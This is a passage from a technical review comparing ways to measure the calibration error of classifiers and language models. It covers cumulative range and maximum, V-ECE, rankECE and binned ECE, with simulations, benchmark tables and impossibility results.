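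In the simulations with 16 answers per bin, calibrated and miscalibrated models had similar binned errors but very different cumulative measures. As the sample size grew, the cumulative measures fell rapidly for the calibrated models and stayed level for the miscalibrated ones. In standard deviations, the maximum stayed around 1.25 and the range around 1.60 for the calibrated models at every sample size, while both kept rising for the miscalibrated models. In one sample of 32,768 answers, where the true accuracy varied on a fine scale, the maximum was 0.012, or 5.5 standard deviations, and the range was 0.023, or 10.2 standard deviations.

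Some evaluators fix the number of answers per bin, as the scoring script for Humanity's Last Exam does. Adding questions to that exam would therefore not lower the noise floor of its binned calibration error, but it would keep lowering the cumulative range of a calibrated model.

### Size and significance

A cumulative measure gives two figures. The raw value measures the size of the miscalibration, and the value in standard deviations measures the strength of the evidence that the model is miscalibrated at all. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' results for an image classifier on ImageNet show how far the two figures can diverge.

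| Images | Number | Maximum | Maximum in standard deviations | Range | Range in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night snake | 1,300 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 0.083 | 6.8 |
| Sidewinder | 1,300 | 0.071 | 5.4 | 0.108 | 8.3 |
| Husky | 1,300 | 0.055 | 4.3 | 0.067 | 5.2 |
| Wild boar | 1,300 | 0.116 | 10.1 | 0.117 | 10.2 |
| Sunglasses | 1,300 | 0.100 | 8.0 | 0.100 | 8.0 |
| All classes | 1,281,167 | 0.033 | 111.7 | 0.033 | 111.7 |

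The full set has the smallest error but by far the strongest evidence of miscalibration. Its standard deviation is 0.0003, so even a range of 0.0008, which few users would care about, would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Reporting only the 111.7 would make a moderate error look enormous. The classifier was trained on these images, so the figures illustrate the measures but are not a guide to its calibration on new photographs.

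The plot for the full set adds detail to the summary numbers. It is nearly flat for the third of the images with scores of at least 0.97, where the classifier is well calibrated. If the whole range of 0.033 comes from the other two thirds, the average gap there is about 5 percentage points.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, report the cumulative range next to the value expected by chance from a calibrated model, so readers can judge size and significance together. They trained a model to predict from census data whether a household in Orange County, California, owns a tablet computer. The model's range was 0.041, 2.5 times the expected value. Recalibration with isotonic regression reduced it to 0.014, slightly below the expected value. With data from all of California, recalibration reduced the range from 0.057 to 0.004, again slightly below the expected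 value.

A small range doesn't rule out a large gap for a few people. Sadatsafavi and Petkau developed a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack from only 500 patients, then tested it on 23,034 others. The cumulative maximum was only 0.0042, yet the model overestimated the risk by an average of 8.6 percentage points for patients whose predicted risk was above 0.23. The plot rose slowly up to that point and then dropped steeply, but the drop was only about 0.005 because roughly 6 percent of the patients had predictions that high. Comparing overall averages would have missed the problem, since the average predicted risk was almost exactly right.

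### Groups of answers and recent use

A cumulative plot of all answers can hide opposite errors in different groups, just as binned ECE did for the model Laya. Guy and colleagues therefore compute the range separately for many groups and look for the worst. Taking the largest raw range doesn't work well, because the smallest groups have the most noise. In the California data, the largest raw range rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration, although recalibration had clearly helped overall. They instead divide each group's range by its standard deviation, take the largest result, and multiply it by the standard deviation for the whole sample. Recalibration lowered this measure from 0.057 to 0.017.

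Papers on language and vision-language models have begun to use the cumulative range. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), on language models that grade other models' answers, computes the range over all answers and also bases a worst-group measure on it. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), on image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, adopts the range because binned ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. It also reports the cumulative maximum and two binned errors in a separate table.

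### Choices that remain

Cumulative measures have no number of bins or bandwidth to adjust, but an evaluator still has to make several smaller choices, and some of them can change a conclusion. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that with these measures "fudging their results is simply impossible."

The choice between maximum and range can reverse a ranking. In the ImageNet table, the classifier looks worse calibrated on night snakes than on sidewinders by the maximum (0.081 against 0.071) but better calibrated by the range (0.083 against 0.108). The two measures are equal when the plot stays on one side of zero, as it nearly does for sunglasses, but the range can be up to twice the maximum when the plot crosses zero. The range is the safer default because it doesn't depend on the direction of sorting.

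Sadatsafavi and Petkau's bridge test is an alternative to testing the cumulative maximum. It has two parts. The first tests whether the plot ends too far from zero, which would mean that the average score is wrong. The second tests how far the plot strays from a straight line between its start and end. Under perfect calibration the two parts are independent in large samples, so their P-values can be combined into one. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 answers, the bridge test detected miscalibration more often than the cumulative maximum in almost every setting. The exceptions were models whose only fault was in the average score. For the heart-attack model developed from 500 patients, the P-value was 0.0098 with the maximum and below 0.001 with the bridge test. Sadatsafavi and Petkau didn't test the range, which may share some of the bridge test's advantage.

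The choice of horizontal axis affects how the plot looks, but not its maximum or range. Tygert uses the share of answers counted, so the slope is the calibration gap. If the axis showed the score itself, the slope would be the gap multiplied by the density of answers at that score, and the plot might be steepest where answers are most crowded rather than where the gap is largest. Sadatsafavi and Petkau instead advance the axis by S(1 − S) for each answer, in proportion to the noise it contributes. This stretches the middle scores and compresses those near 0 and 1. The bridge test does depend on the choice of axis, because the axis determines where the straight line runs.

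Evaluators have two other decisions to make. Answers with the same score have no natural order, so evaluators can shuffle or average them. To find the gap at one particular score rather than over a wide range, they also have to choose how to smooth the plot. Gupta and colleagues use a spline with six knots, the points where its pieces join, in their main experiments and 14 in another. Choosing the number of knots is much like choosing the number of bins.

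These choices leave much less room for adjustment than the number of bins does. An evaluator who specifies the range in advance and states how ties are handled has little left to vary.

### Does binning need "infinitely denser" data?

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' strongest claim is that binned error requires "infinitely denser" observations than cumulative measures do. Guy and colleagues repeat this claim and cite a 2023 proof by Lee and colleagues that methods based on histograms or kernels must trade off noise against resolution.

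To eventually detect every kind of miscalibration, a binned measure needs ever narrower bins, with the number of answers in each growing without bound. A cumulative measure has no bins, so the ratio between the amounts of data the two measures need is infinite in the limit of unlimited data. At any actual sample size the ratio is finite, and common binning rules put more answers in each bin as the sample grows. If the number of bins is the cube root of the number of answers, n, each bin holds 100 answers when n is 1,000 and 10,000 when n is a million. The theorem about noise that never averages out doesn't apply to such bins, so a calibrated model's binned error also falls to zero as n grows.

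Under the cube-root rule, halving the noise in binned ECE takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many for the cumulative range. With a fixed number of bins, such as 15, the noise in binned ECE falls as fast as it does in the cumulative range, but errors that cancel within a bin stay hidden no matter how large the sample is.

Part of the contrast in Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' experiments also comes from weighting each bin by its width rather than by its share of the answers. Suppose there are ten equal-width bins, and 990 answers have scores near 0.98 while ten have scores near 0.55. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.013 if bins are weighted by width and 0.005 if they are weighted by count, because weighting by width gives the ten noisy answers as much weight as the other 990. Cumulative measures weight every answer equally, so comparing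 them with the usual ECE, which weights bins by count, would have been fairer. The theorem doesn't depend on the weighting, since noise also persists in the usual ECE if the number of answers per bin stays limited as the sample grows.

For some kinds of miscalibration, binning needs less data than cumulative measures do. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the calibration gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 in 100 equal steps. Each step moves the cumulative plot by only 0.002. With 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the plot's end point is about 0.015, so the movement is too small to distinguish from noise. With 200 equal-width bins across the same range, the squared binned error would be more than four standard deviations above its noise floor. Cumulative measures would detect this gap with enough data, but the theory that guarantees this doesn't limit how much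 data they might need. Few real models are likely to have a gap like this.

In the original paper, Tygert made a more modest case for cumulative plots. In simulations with 1,000 or 10,000 evenly spread scores, cumulative plots and reliability diagrams both worked well. With 100, the reliability diagrams became hard to interpret, while the cumulative plot still showed roughly the right gap at scores below 0.2 and above 0.8. Tygert described the cumulative plots' overall advantage in these tests as mild, and suggested that choosing between the two might be a matter of convenience and personal preference.

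## The case for estimating the same error without bins

Cumulative measures avoid bins by measuring a different quantity. Other researchers think the true calibration error is the right target and would change only how it is estimated. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) objects that a cumulative score has no intuitive interpretation and is better suited to testing for perfect calibration than to comparing how badly models are miscalibrated.

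Two methods from 2026 estimate the same error without bins. V-ECE uses some of the answers to learn a correction to the scores, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. rankECE multiplies the errors of answers with neighbouring scores.

### Calibration error as avoidable loss

Suppose an evaluator knew the true frequency of success at every score, written C, and replaced each score S with it. The average Brier score would fall by exactly the true squared calibration error:

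$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-S)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-C)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(C-S)^2\big]$$

A model that always gives a probability of 0.9 and is right 80 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.17. Changing every probability to 0.8 lowers the Brier score to 0.16, and the difference of 0.01 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.8. CORP calculates its miscalibration component in the same way, using isotonic regression to correct the probabilities.

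Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper scoring rule does the same for the absolute error. Under such a rule, the penalty for a small mistake in a probability grows with the square of the mistake at nearly every score. The absolute error needs a penalty proportional to the mistake, which requires a loss function with a sharp corner at the score. One function cannot have a corner at every possible score, so V-ECE uses a separate loss function for each score, with its corner at that score.

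If a recalibration map g turns the score S into g(S), the improvement in this loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}\big(g(S_i)-S_i\big)\,(Y_i-S_i)$$

The sign is 1 if the map raises the score, −1 if the map lowers it, and 0 if the score stays the same. If the map gives the true frequencies, the improvement equals the true calibration error, apart from sampling noise. The signs play the same role as the test functions in kernel calibration errors, but V-ECE learns them from the data instead of restricting how fast they can change.

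### Learning on some answers, measuring on others

The calculation uses cross-validation. The evaluator

1. divides the answers at random into five parts;
2. sets one part aside and fits a recalibration map to the other four;
3. takes outcome minus score for each answer in the part set aside, and reverses its sign if the map lowers that score;
4. repeats this for every part, averages over all the answers, and reports zero if the average is negative.

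A simplified version splits the ten answers from the worked example into two halves, odd-numbered and even-numbered. The map adds one constant to every score, equal to the average of outcome minus score on the answers used for fitting. On the odd-numbered answers these differences add up to +0.35, so the map fitted there raises the even-numbered scores, which contributes −0.90. On the even-numbered answers they add up to −0.90, so the map fitted there lowers the odd-numbered scores, which contributes −0.35. The estimate is −1.25/10, or −0.125, which the evaluator reports as zero. If each half had used its own correction, the estimate would have been +0.125, entirely because the same answers were used for fitting and measuring.

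Holding answers out makes the estimate a lower bound on average. The evaluator fits the map without the outcomes used to judge it, so chance patterns in those outcomes cannot systematically inflate the estimate. At a score where the calibration gap has size r, a held-out answer contributes r on average if the map moves the score in the right direction, and −r if it moves it in the wrong direction. The average over all scores therefore cannot exceed the true calibration error, although a single estimate can still be too high by chance. The argument also assumes independent answers, so an evaluator should keep questions about the same passage in the same part of the data.

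Replacing negative estimates with zero weakens the guarantee slightly because it raises the average estimate. That average can then exceed the true error, but by no more than about the sampling noise.

Berta and colleagues show that no estimator of calibration error is right on average for every model, although such an estimator would be better than a lower bound. Suppose a model always gives a score of 0.5. With n answers, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the model's accuracy. The true calibration error is the distance between that accuracy and 0.5, which is not a polynomial because it has a corner at 0.5, so no estimator's expected value can match it at every accuracy.

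### Why only the direction of the correction matters

Finding the true frequency at every score is hard, but the formula for the absolute error uses only the sign of the correction. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time when its score is 0.9. The table shows the average improvement for four corrected scores.

| Corrected score | Absolute version | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
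| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.0300 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.0125 |

In the absolute version, any corrected score below 0.9 recovers the whole gap of 0.10, even if it is far too low. The squared version recovers the full 0.01 only when the corrected score is exactly right.

A correction in the wrong direction lowers the estimate by twice the gap, because the gap is subtracted instead of added. Such mistakes are most likely where the model is nearly calibrated, and they have little effect there because the gap is small. A crude recalibration map can therefore give a good estimate of the absolute error.

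The default map in V-ECE applies temperature scaling, then a correction made of small decision trees. Fitting it involves training 40 tree models and takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop, compared with a tenth of a millisecond for binned ECE. Berta and colleagues chose this map by comparing estimates on real outcomes. Every held-out estimate is too low on average, so the map with the largest typical estimate should be closest to the truth. For the absolute error on 149 binary classifiers, the average ranks of six maps ranged only from 3.15 for the default to 4.06 for equal-mass bins. If there were no preference among the maps, each would have an average rank of 3.5.

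This way of choosing a map is safe across many classifiers. But an evaluator who tries six maps on one model and reports the largest estimate can no longer treat it as a lower bound, because it is partly the largest by chance. The evaluator therefore has to fix the map in advance, much as with the number of bins.

V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. When the score is a model's confidence in its own answer, the answers whose scores the map lowers contribute the overconfident part of the error, and the others contribute the underconfident part. In a simulated model with equal amounts of both, the method split the error evenly. Another version of V-ECE ignores gaps smaller than a tolerance the evaluator sets, such as 2 percentage points.

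A lower bound can show that a model is miscalibrated but not that it is well calibrated, because a poor map also gives an estimate near zero. Ciosek and colleagues give an upper bound. They fit a step function to the outcomes of some answers, with a penalty on its total movement up and down, and measure the average distance between this function and the scores of other answers. They then add margins for sampling noise and for errors in the fit. The true calibration error is below the resulting sum with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, provided that the total movement of the true frequency has a known limit. If the frequency never falls as the score rises, that limit is 1.

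The margins can be large. If the fitted function also moves by 1 in total, and the four sources of error share the 5 percent risk equally, one of the margins is about 0.21 with 500 answers for fitting and 0.07 with 5,000. Evaluators who cannot assume any limit on the movement can add a small random amount to each score before using it. This makes the frequency change gradually with the new score and gives tighter limits, but those limits apply to the altered model.

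### Multiplying the errors of neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber estimate the squared calibration error with rankECE, without a recalibration map. Squaring the difference between one answer's outcome and its score would mostly measure chance. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, that square averages 0.16 for answers with a score of 0.8. But if two answers have the same score, chance affects their outcomes independently, so the product of their differences equals the squared calibration gap on average.

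Exact matches may be rare, so rankECE uses neighbours in the sorted list:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i-S_i)(Y_{i+1}-S_{i+1})$$

where the answers run from the lowest score to the highest. The formula has no settings, although tied scores need an extra rule. The ten answers give these products:

| Neighbours | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
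| Product | −0.278 | −0.215 | −0.255 | −0.179 | +0.057 | −0.183 | −0.100 | +0.008 | +0.002 |

They add up to −1.14, and dividing by ten gives −0.11. The result is negative because right and wrong answers mostly alternate, so the differences of neighbours tend to have opposite signs. As with the noise-corrected binned error, a negative value can only be due to chance, since the average of rankECE over repeated tests is never negative.

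For a perfectly calibrated model with these ten scores, rankECE averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.054. The estimate of −0.11 is unusually low, but only a large positive value would be evidence of miscalibration. In large samples the distribution is close to normal, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[S^2(1-S)^2\big]}{n}}$$

so an evaluator can test for miscalibration without simulating outcomes.

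### What rankECE guarantees

On average, rankECE is never above the true squared error, and it falls short by at most (1 + V)/n, where V is the total movement of the calibration gap across the score range. If the true frequency never falls as the score rises, V is at most 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.003 with 1,000 answers. This is small compared with a squared error of 0.04 (a root-mean-square error of 20 percentage points), but larger than a squared error of 0.0025 (5 points). Any estimator of the true calibration error needs an assumption of this kind.

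Chatterjee and Barber also prove that, for any set of K bins, the average of rankECE is at least the squared binned error in the whole population minus 4K/n. With ten bins and 1,000 answers, the subtracted term is 0.04, so the bound is weak for moderate errors until samples are much larger. They also show, without any assumption about the gap, that a single estimate from 1,000 answers falls within about 0.10 of its average with 95 percent probability, which is only a loose guarantee.

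Under normal approximations, with S(1 − S) at 0.15 and 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of rankECE for a calibrated model is 0.0047. That is about seven times the standard deviation of the debiased squared error with ten equal-mass bins, which is about 0.0007. Using pairs of neighbours is like using a separate bin for every two answers, which gives very fine resolution but averages out little noise.

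Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points at every score, then with 1,000 answers rankECE averages about half a standard deviation above zero, while the end point of the cumulative difference plot is about four standard deviations from zero. rankECE would need about 60,000 answers to give equally strong evidence.

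The order reverses in the earlier example, where the gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 in 100 steps. With 1,000 answers, rankECE averages about 0.032, more than four standard deviations above zero, while the cumulative plot barely shows the gap. The default map in V-ECE would miss most of this gap because its trees can split the scores at no more than 32 points. Even rankECE fails once the gap changes direction so often that neighbouring answers no longer have similar gaps.

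### Tests of rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with four rules for choosing the number of bins, using nine simulated curves of accuracy against score. The average rankECE estimate approached the true value quickly as the sample grew, even for curves with spikes or rapid oscillation, where the square-root and cube-root rules needed much larger samples.

They found the same pattern with the four sentiment classifiers, on both Amazon and Yelp reviews. For each classifier, they drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews from a set of 50,000 and repeated each draw 100 times. The true error of a real classifier is unknown, so they used a debiased binned estimate from all 50,000 reviews as the reference. Across the four classifiers, rankECE was substantially closer to this reference than binned error was.

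These experiments are good evidence that rankECE has little bias. They provide less evidence about how far a single estimate can be from the true value, because the reported figures are averages over 100 repetitions. The binned estimates in the comparison were also not corrected for bias. Subtracting noise would have removed most of the upward bias of the rule that uses n/20 bins, so comparing rankECE with a debiased binned estimate would have been a harder test.

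In simulations, rankECE as a test for perfect calibration detected miscalibration about as often as the stronger of two kernel tests. With 500 answers, it took about 0.025 milliseconds, compared with 60 milliseconds for the kernel test. In the main simulation, though, answers with scores near 1 were almost always wrong, which is a much larger error than the ones most evaluators need a test to find.

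### A benchmark with known errors

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) collects predictions from tabular and image classifiers to compare recalibration methods. Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary and 168 multi-class classifiers from CalArena's tabular part. These classifiers include linear models, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, with 915 to 10,177 test answers each.

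The benchmark is semi-synthetic, with real scores and simulated outcomes. For each classifier, the team fitted a separate prediction model, TabICLv2, to between 8,000 and 10,000 scores and real outcomes from outside the test set. They treated the fitted frequencies as the truth and used them to draw new outcomes for the test scores, three times per classifier. The true calibration error is therefore known exactly, and the gaps between scores and frequencies resemble those of real models. Each estimator received only the scores and the new outcomes.

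The comparison covers 17 binary estimators. Six estimate the error directly, from bins, smoothing or the distance between the scores and a fitted map. Three fit a map and measure the improvement on the same answers used to fit it. The other eight are versions of V-ECE, which measures the improvement on held-out answers. In the table, an accuracy figure of 0 means an estimator was always exact, and 1 means it was always the worst. The ranking column gives the average correlation between the estimated and true order of the eight models on each dataset. All columns except the last concern the absolute error.

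| Estimator | Accuracy figure | Median estimate ÷ truth | Too high (%) | Ranking | Accuracy figure, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, beta calibration | 0.20 | 0.84 | 24 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| V-ECE, quadratic scaling | 0.20 | 0.82 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| V-ECE, default map | 0.21 | 0.84 | 27 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Same-answer improvement, equal-width bins | 0.22 | 1.20 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
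| Binned ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 0.24 | 1.21 | 75 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| V-ECE, isotonic regression | 0.25 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| V-ECE, temperature scaling | 0.28 | 0.71 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0.28 | 1.33 | 88 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Distance to isotonic steps | 0.29 | 1.40 | 93 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Same-answer improvement, equal-mass bins | 0.29 | 0.93 | 41 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
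| V-ECE, kernel regression | 0.30 | 0.67 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| V-ECE, equal-width bins | 0.32 | 0.59 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| SmoothECE | 0.33 | 1.43 | 87 | 0.78 | – |
| V-ECE, equal-mass bins | 0.41 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Same-answer improvement, isotonic regression | 0.66 | 1.97 | 98 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Distance to kernel regression | 0.78 | 2.20 | 97 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Debiased binned error, 15 equal-width bins | – | – | – | – | 0.09 |

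These figures come from the appendix of the October 2026 revision, which doesn't always match the main text. For the absolute error, Berta and colleagues report in the main text that binned ECE with equal-mass bins is statistically tied with default V-ECE. In the appendix, binned ECE is significantly less accurate, though the gap is small (0.24 against 0.21). For the squared error, V-ECE is ahead of the debiased binned error in the main text, but in the appendix the debiased error is slightly ahead and the two are statistically tied.

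On either account, V-ECE is not much more accurate than the best binned estimates of binary calibration. The estimators differ much more in the direction of their errors. In the main text, all estimators that fit and measure on the same answers, except the same-answer improvement with equal-mass bins, were too high on 69 to 98 percent of the simulated test sets, compared with 13 to 34 percent for versions of V-ECE. In the appendix, the corresponding ranges are 72 to 98 percent and 6 to 27 percent.

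Most of these binary classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. With 3,000 answers and S(1 − S) at 0.15, the noise floor of 15 equal-mass bins is about 0.02. The results therefore mostly show how estimators behave when noise is at least as large as the error. The same conditions explain why SmoothECE was usually too high, even though smoothing hides some error when data are plentiful.

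The choice of map still affects V-ECE. Its median estimate was 84 percent of the true absolute error with the default map and 48 percent with equal-mass bins. For the squared error, the default map recovered only 48 percent, which is expected because the squared error depends on the size of the correction as well as its direction.

V-ECE was worse at ranking binary models than ordinary equal-width ECE and the distance to isotonic steps. Its correlation with the true order was 0.66, against 0.79 for each of the other two. Those two also picked the best-calibrated of the eight models 59 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for V-ECE and 12.5 percent for guessing. An estimator that is too high by a similar amount for every model can still rank them correctly. Replacing negative estimates with zero probably hurts V-ECE here, because it creates ties between well-calibrated models.

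The case for V-ECE is stronger with more than two classes. The multi-class part of the benchmark compares each class's probability with its true frequency. Binning works badly for this because the bins would have to divide a space with many dimensions. The table covers the sum of the absolute gaps between probability and frequency over all classes.

| Estimator | Accuracy figure | Median estimate ÷ truth | Too high (%) | Ranking |
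|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default map | 0.27 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.89 |
| V-ECE, structured matrix scaling | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.76 |
| V-ECE, temperature scaling | 0.36 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.65 |
| V-ECE, kernel regression | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Distance to kernel regression | 0.91 | 2.31 | 98 | 0.73 |

Default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than every alternative, and the same held for two other multi-class errors. The main text again gives a different figure for how often it was too high, 5 to 10 percent. Both kernel rows use the same fitted map, which makes its prediction for each answer without using that answer's outcome. Measuring how far the map moves the scores gives more than twice the true error, because noise in the map counts as distance, while measuring how much the map improves the scores gives about half the true error. To prevent overestimates, the evaluator therefore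 has to measure improvement instead of distance, as well as hold answers out.

The benchmark tests no cumulative measures, so we can't tell from it whether V-ECE should replace them. Scoring the cumulative range against the true calibration error would have been unfair when a model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. But the ranking test doesn't require the estimators to share a scale, so it could have included the cumulative range. The benchmark also leaves out rankECE.

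None of the data are language-model confidence scores. *CalArena* covers only tables and images. Language-model evaluations often have a few hundred questions and many answers with the same stated confidence. With 300 questions, V-ECE would have to learn the direction of each correction from 240 answers, about a third as many as in the smallest test set here.

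## Whether cumulative measures measure the same thing

The cumulative range is smaller than the true calibration error when a model is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. How much smaller it can be depends on how often the calibration gap changes sign.

### One change of sign can halve the value

With unlimited data, the cumulative range R is the largest net error over any interval I of scores:

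$$R = \max_I \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(S)\,\mathbf{1}(S\in I)\big]\Big|$$

Here r(S) is the calibration gap at score S. If the gap changes sign k times across the score range, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|r(S)|}{k+1} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|r(S)|$$

The right-hand side is the absolute calibration error. It is an upper limit because of the triangle inequality, which also prevents the population binned error from exceeding the absolute calibration error. The lower limit comes from splitting the scores into k + 1 stretches at the points where the gap changes sign. Nothing cancels within a stretch, so the sizes of the stretches' net errors add up to the absolute calibration error. The largest is therefore at least the absolute calibration error divided by k + 1, and the range is at least as large as the net error of any one stretch.

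If the gap never changes sign, k is zero and the two measures are equal. A single change of sign can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is overconfident by 6 percentage points at every score, while model B is underconfident by 10 points on the lower-scoring half of its answers and overconfident by 10 points on the other half. Model A has a true error of 0.06 and a range of 0.06. Model B has a true error of 0.10, but its cumulative plot climbs to 0.05 and then returns to zero, so its range is only 0.05. B therefore ranks as better calibrated by the range, even though its true error is larger.

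Model B is the worst case for a single crossing, because its two halves cancel completely. If the two stretches contributed 0.08 and 0.02 to the error instead, the range would be 0.08. A reader could spot the problem with B from the plot, which has a clear peak in the middle. Adding up the sizes of the plot's rises and falls between its main turning points would recover the true error. But the evaluator would have to decide which turns are real and which are noise, which is the same problem as choosing bins.

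### Fifty stretches that cancel

The lower limit is exact for the oscillating gap that Chatterjee and Barber study. In one version, the scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 for 25 full cycles, which makes 50 stretches with 2 percent of the answers each. The absolute calibration error is 0.2. A single stretch has a net error of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, and the next one cancels it, so the cumulative range is 0.004.

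A range this small is hard to distinguish from noise unless the sample is very large. S(1 − S) averages 0.22 for these scores, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected range of about 1.60 × √(0.22/n). With 1,000 answers this is 0.024, six times the signal. It falls to 0.004, the size of the signal, only at about 35,000 answers.

Coarse bins do little better. Each of the six occupied bins of width 0.1 covers just over four cycles, and all but a sixth of a cycle cancels out. Even with unlimited data, the binned ECE is 0.008 with ten bins and 0.012 with fifteen. With ten bins, the noise floor takes about 13,000 answers to fall to 0.008, whereas rankECE can detect this gap with 1,000.

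For a real model to behave this way, its accuracy would have to drop by 40 percentage points 25 times as its confidence rose. That is unlikely for a trained classifier, whose accuracy usually rises with its confidence. If accuracy never falls, confidence must rise by at least 0.4 for the gap to go from +0.2 to −0.2, so very few swings that large are possible.

Smaller gaps can still alternate in sign. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while accuracy rises in five steps, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model is underconfident at the start of each step and overconfident at the end. Its true error is 0.05 and its cumulative range is 0.005. This could happen if a model could distinguish only five levels of difficulty but spread its scores within each level.

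*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a less contrived example. It fits a logistic regression, whose predictions can only rise or only fall with the input, to an event that is common at both ends of the input and rare in the middle. The fitted model gives almost every case a score near one third, so it is underconfident at both ends and overconfident in the middle. The error changes sign twice, and the true error is about 0.26. The measured cumulative range averages 0.136, about half of that. Binned ECE with ten equal-width bins misses even more of the error, averaging only 0.064, because most of the scores fall into one or two bins.

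### No estimator works for every model

Evaluators cannot rule out rapid oscillation by looking at the data. Chatterjee and Barber state this as a theorem, which they adapt from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Take any formula that turns n scores and outcomes into an estimate of the squared calibration error. If the model can give every score in some interval around c, then for some pattern of outcomes the formula's average is wrong by at least

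$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

For c = 0.5 this is 0.125, and n doesn't appear in it, so more data doesn't help.

Two models whose scores are all very close to 0.5 show why. The first is right half the time at every score. For the second, the scores are divided into billions of tiny cells, and a coin toss for each cell decides whether the model is always right or always wrong there. A test with a thousand questions will almost never include two answers from the same cell, so the outcomes look like coin tosses for both models. Yet the first model has a squared calibration error of zero and the second has one of 0.25. Any formula that estimates this error from the test results gives nearly the same average for both models, so that average must be off by about 0.125 or more for at least one of them.

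The same reasoning restricts how tight a confidence limit can be. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates consider methods that report an upper limit on the absolute calibration error that holds with, say, 95 percent probability for every possible model. When scores don't repeat, this limit must usually be at least the average distance between each score and its outcome. For a perfectly calibrated model with scores near 0.8, that distance is about 0.32, so the limit would be useless because the true calibration error is zero.

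Estimates of the true error can still be useful, because for any one model, rankECE approaches the true squared error as the sample grows. But the theorem shows that no sample size is large enough for all models, so a guarantee needs an assumption about how much the true frequency changes. Assuming that it changes continuously isn't enough, as Ciosek and colleagues note, citing a 2023 proof by Lee and colleagues, because a continuous curve can go up and down any number of times.

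When scores hardly repeat, an evaluator cannot show that a model's true calibration error is at most 5 percentage points without making an assumption, whichever estimator they use. Showing that the error is at least 5 points requires no such assumption, because V-ECE, rankECE and the population binned error are, on average, no greater than the true error. The cumulative range, after allowing for noise, also gives a lower limit. The true error can still be the quantity that users care about, even though an upper limit on it depends on an assumption.

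The same limit applies to recalibration. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that a method can guarantee calibration for every distribution only if it uses some form of binning. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, showed that if a method guarantees a low calibration error after seeing n answers, the model it produces must usually give nearly all answers one of at most n² different scores. Platt scaling fits a smooth logistic curve to the scores, so it cannot have such a guarantee.

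### Measures for people who act on a threshold

Rossellini and colleagues want a calibration measure to be both testable and actionable. A measure is testable if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a finite sample without assumptions about the model. It is actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions for someone who trusts the scores. The true calibration error is actionable but not testable.

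They propose cutoff calibration error, which is the quantity R above, the population form of the cumulative range. They prove that with probability 1 − δ, the estimate from n answers is within

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the true value, for any model. The constant is far too cautious for planning a test. Taken literally, it asks for about 200,000 answers to be within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. But it proves that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size whatever the model does, which nobody can prove for the true calibration error.

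The argument that the measure is actionable can be shown with an example. Suppose a company sends a model's answer to a customer when the score is at least 0.8, and has a person check it otherwise. Sending a wrong answer incurs a loss of 0.8, and holding back a right one incurs a loss of 0.2. The best threshold is then 0.8 if the scores are calibrated, but a lower one, such as 0.7, might be better if they are not.

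1. Lowering the threshold changes the decision only for scores between 0.7 and 0.8.
2. Sending one of those answers saves 0.2 if it is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. In both cases the saving is the outcome minus 0.8.
3. Every score in the interval is below 0.8, so the saving is smaller than the outcome minus the score.
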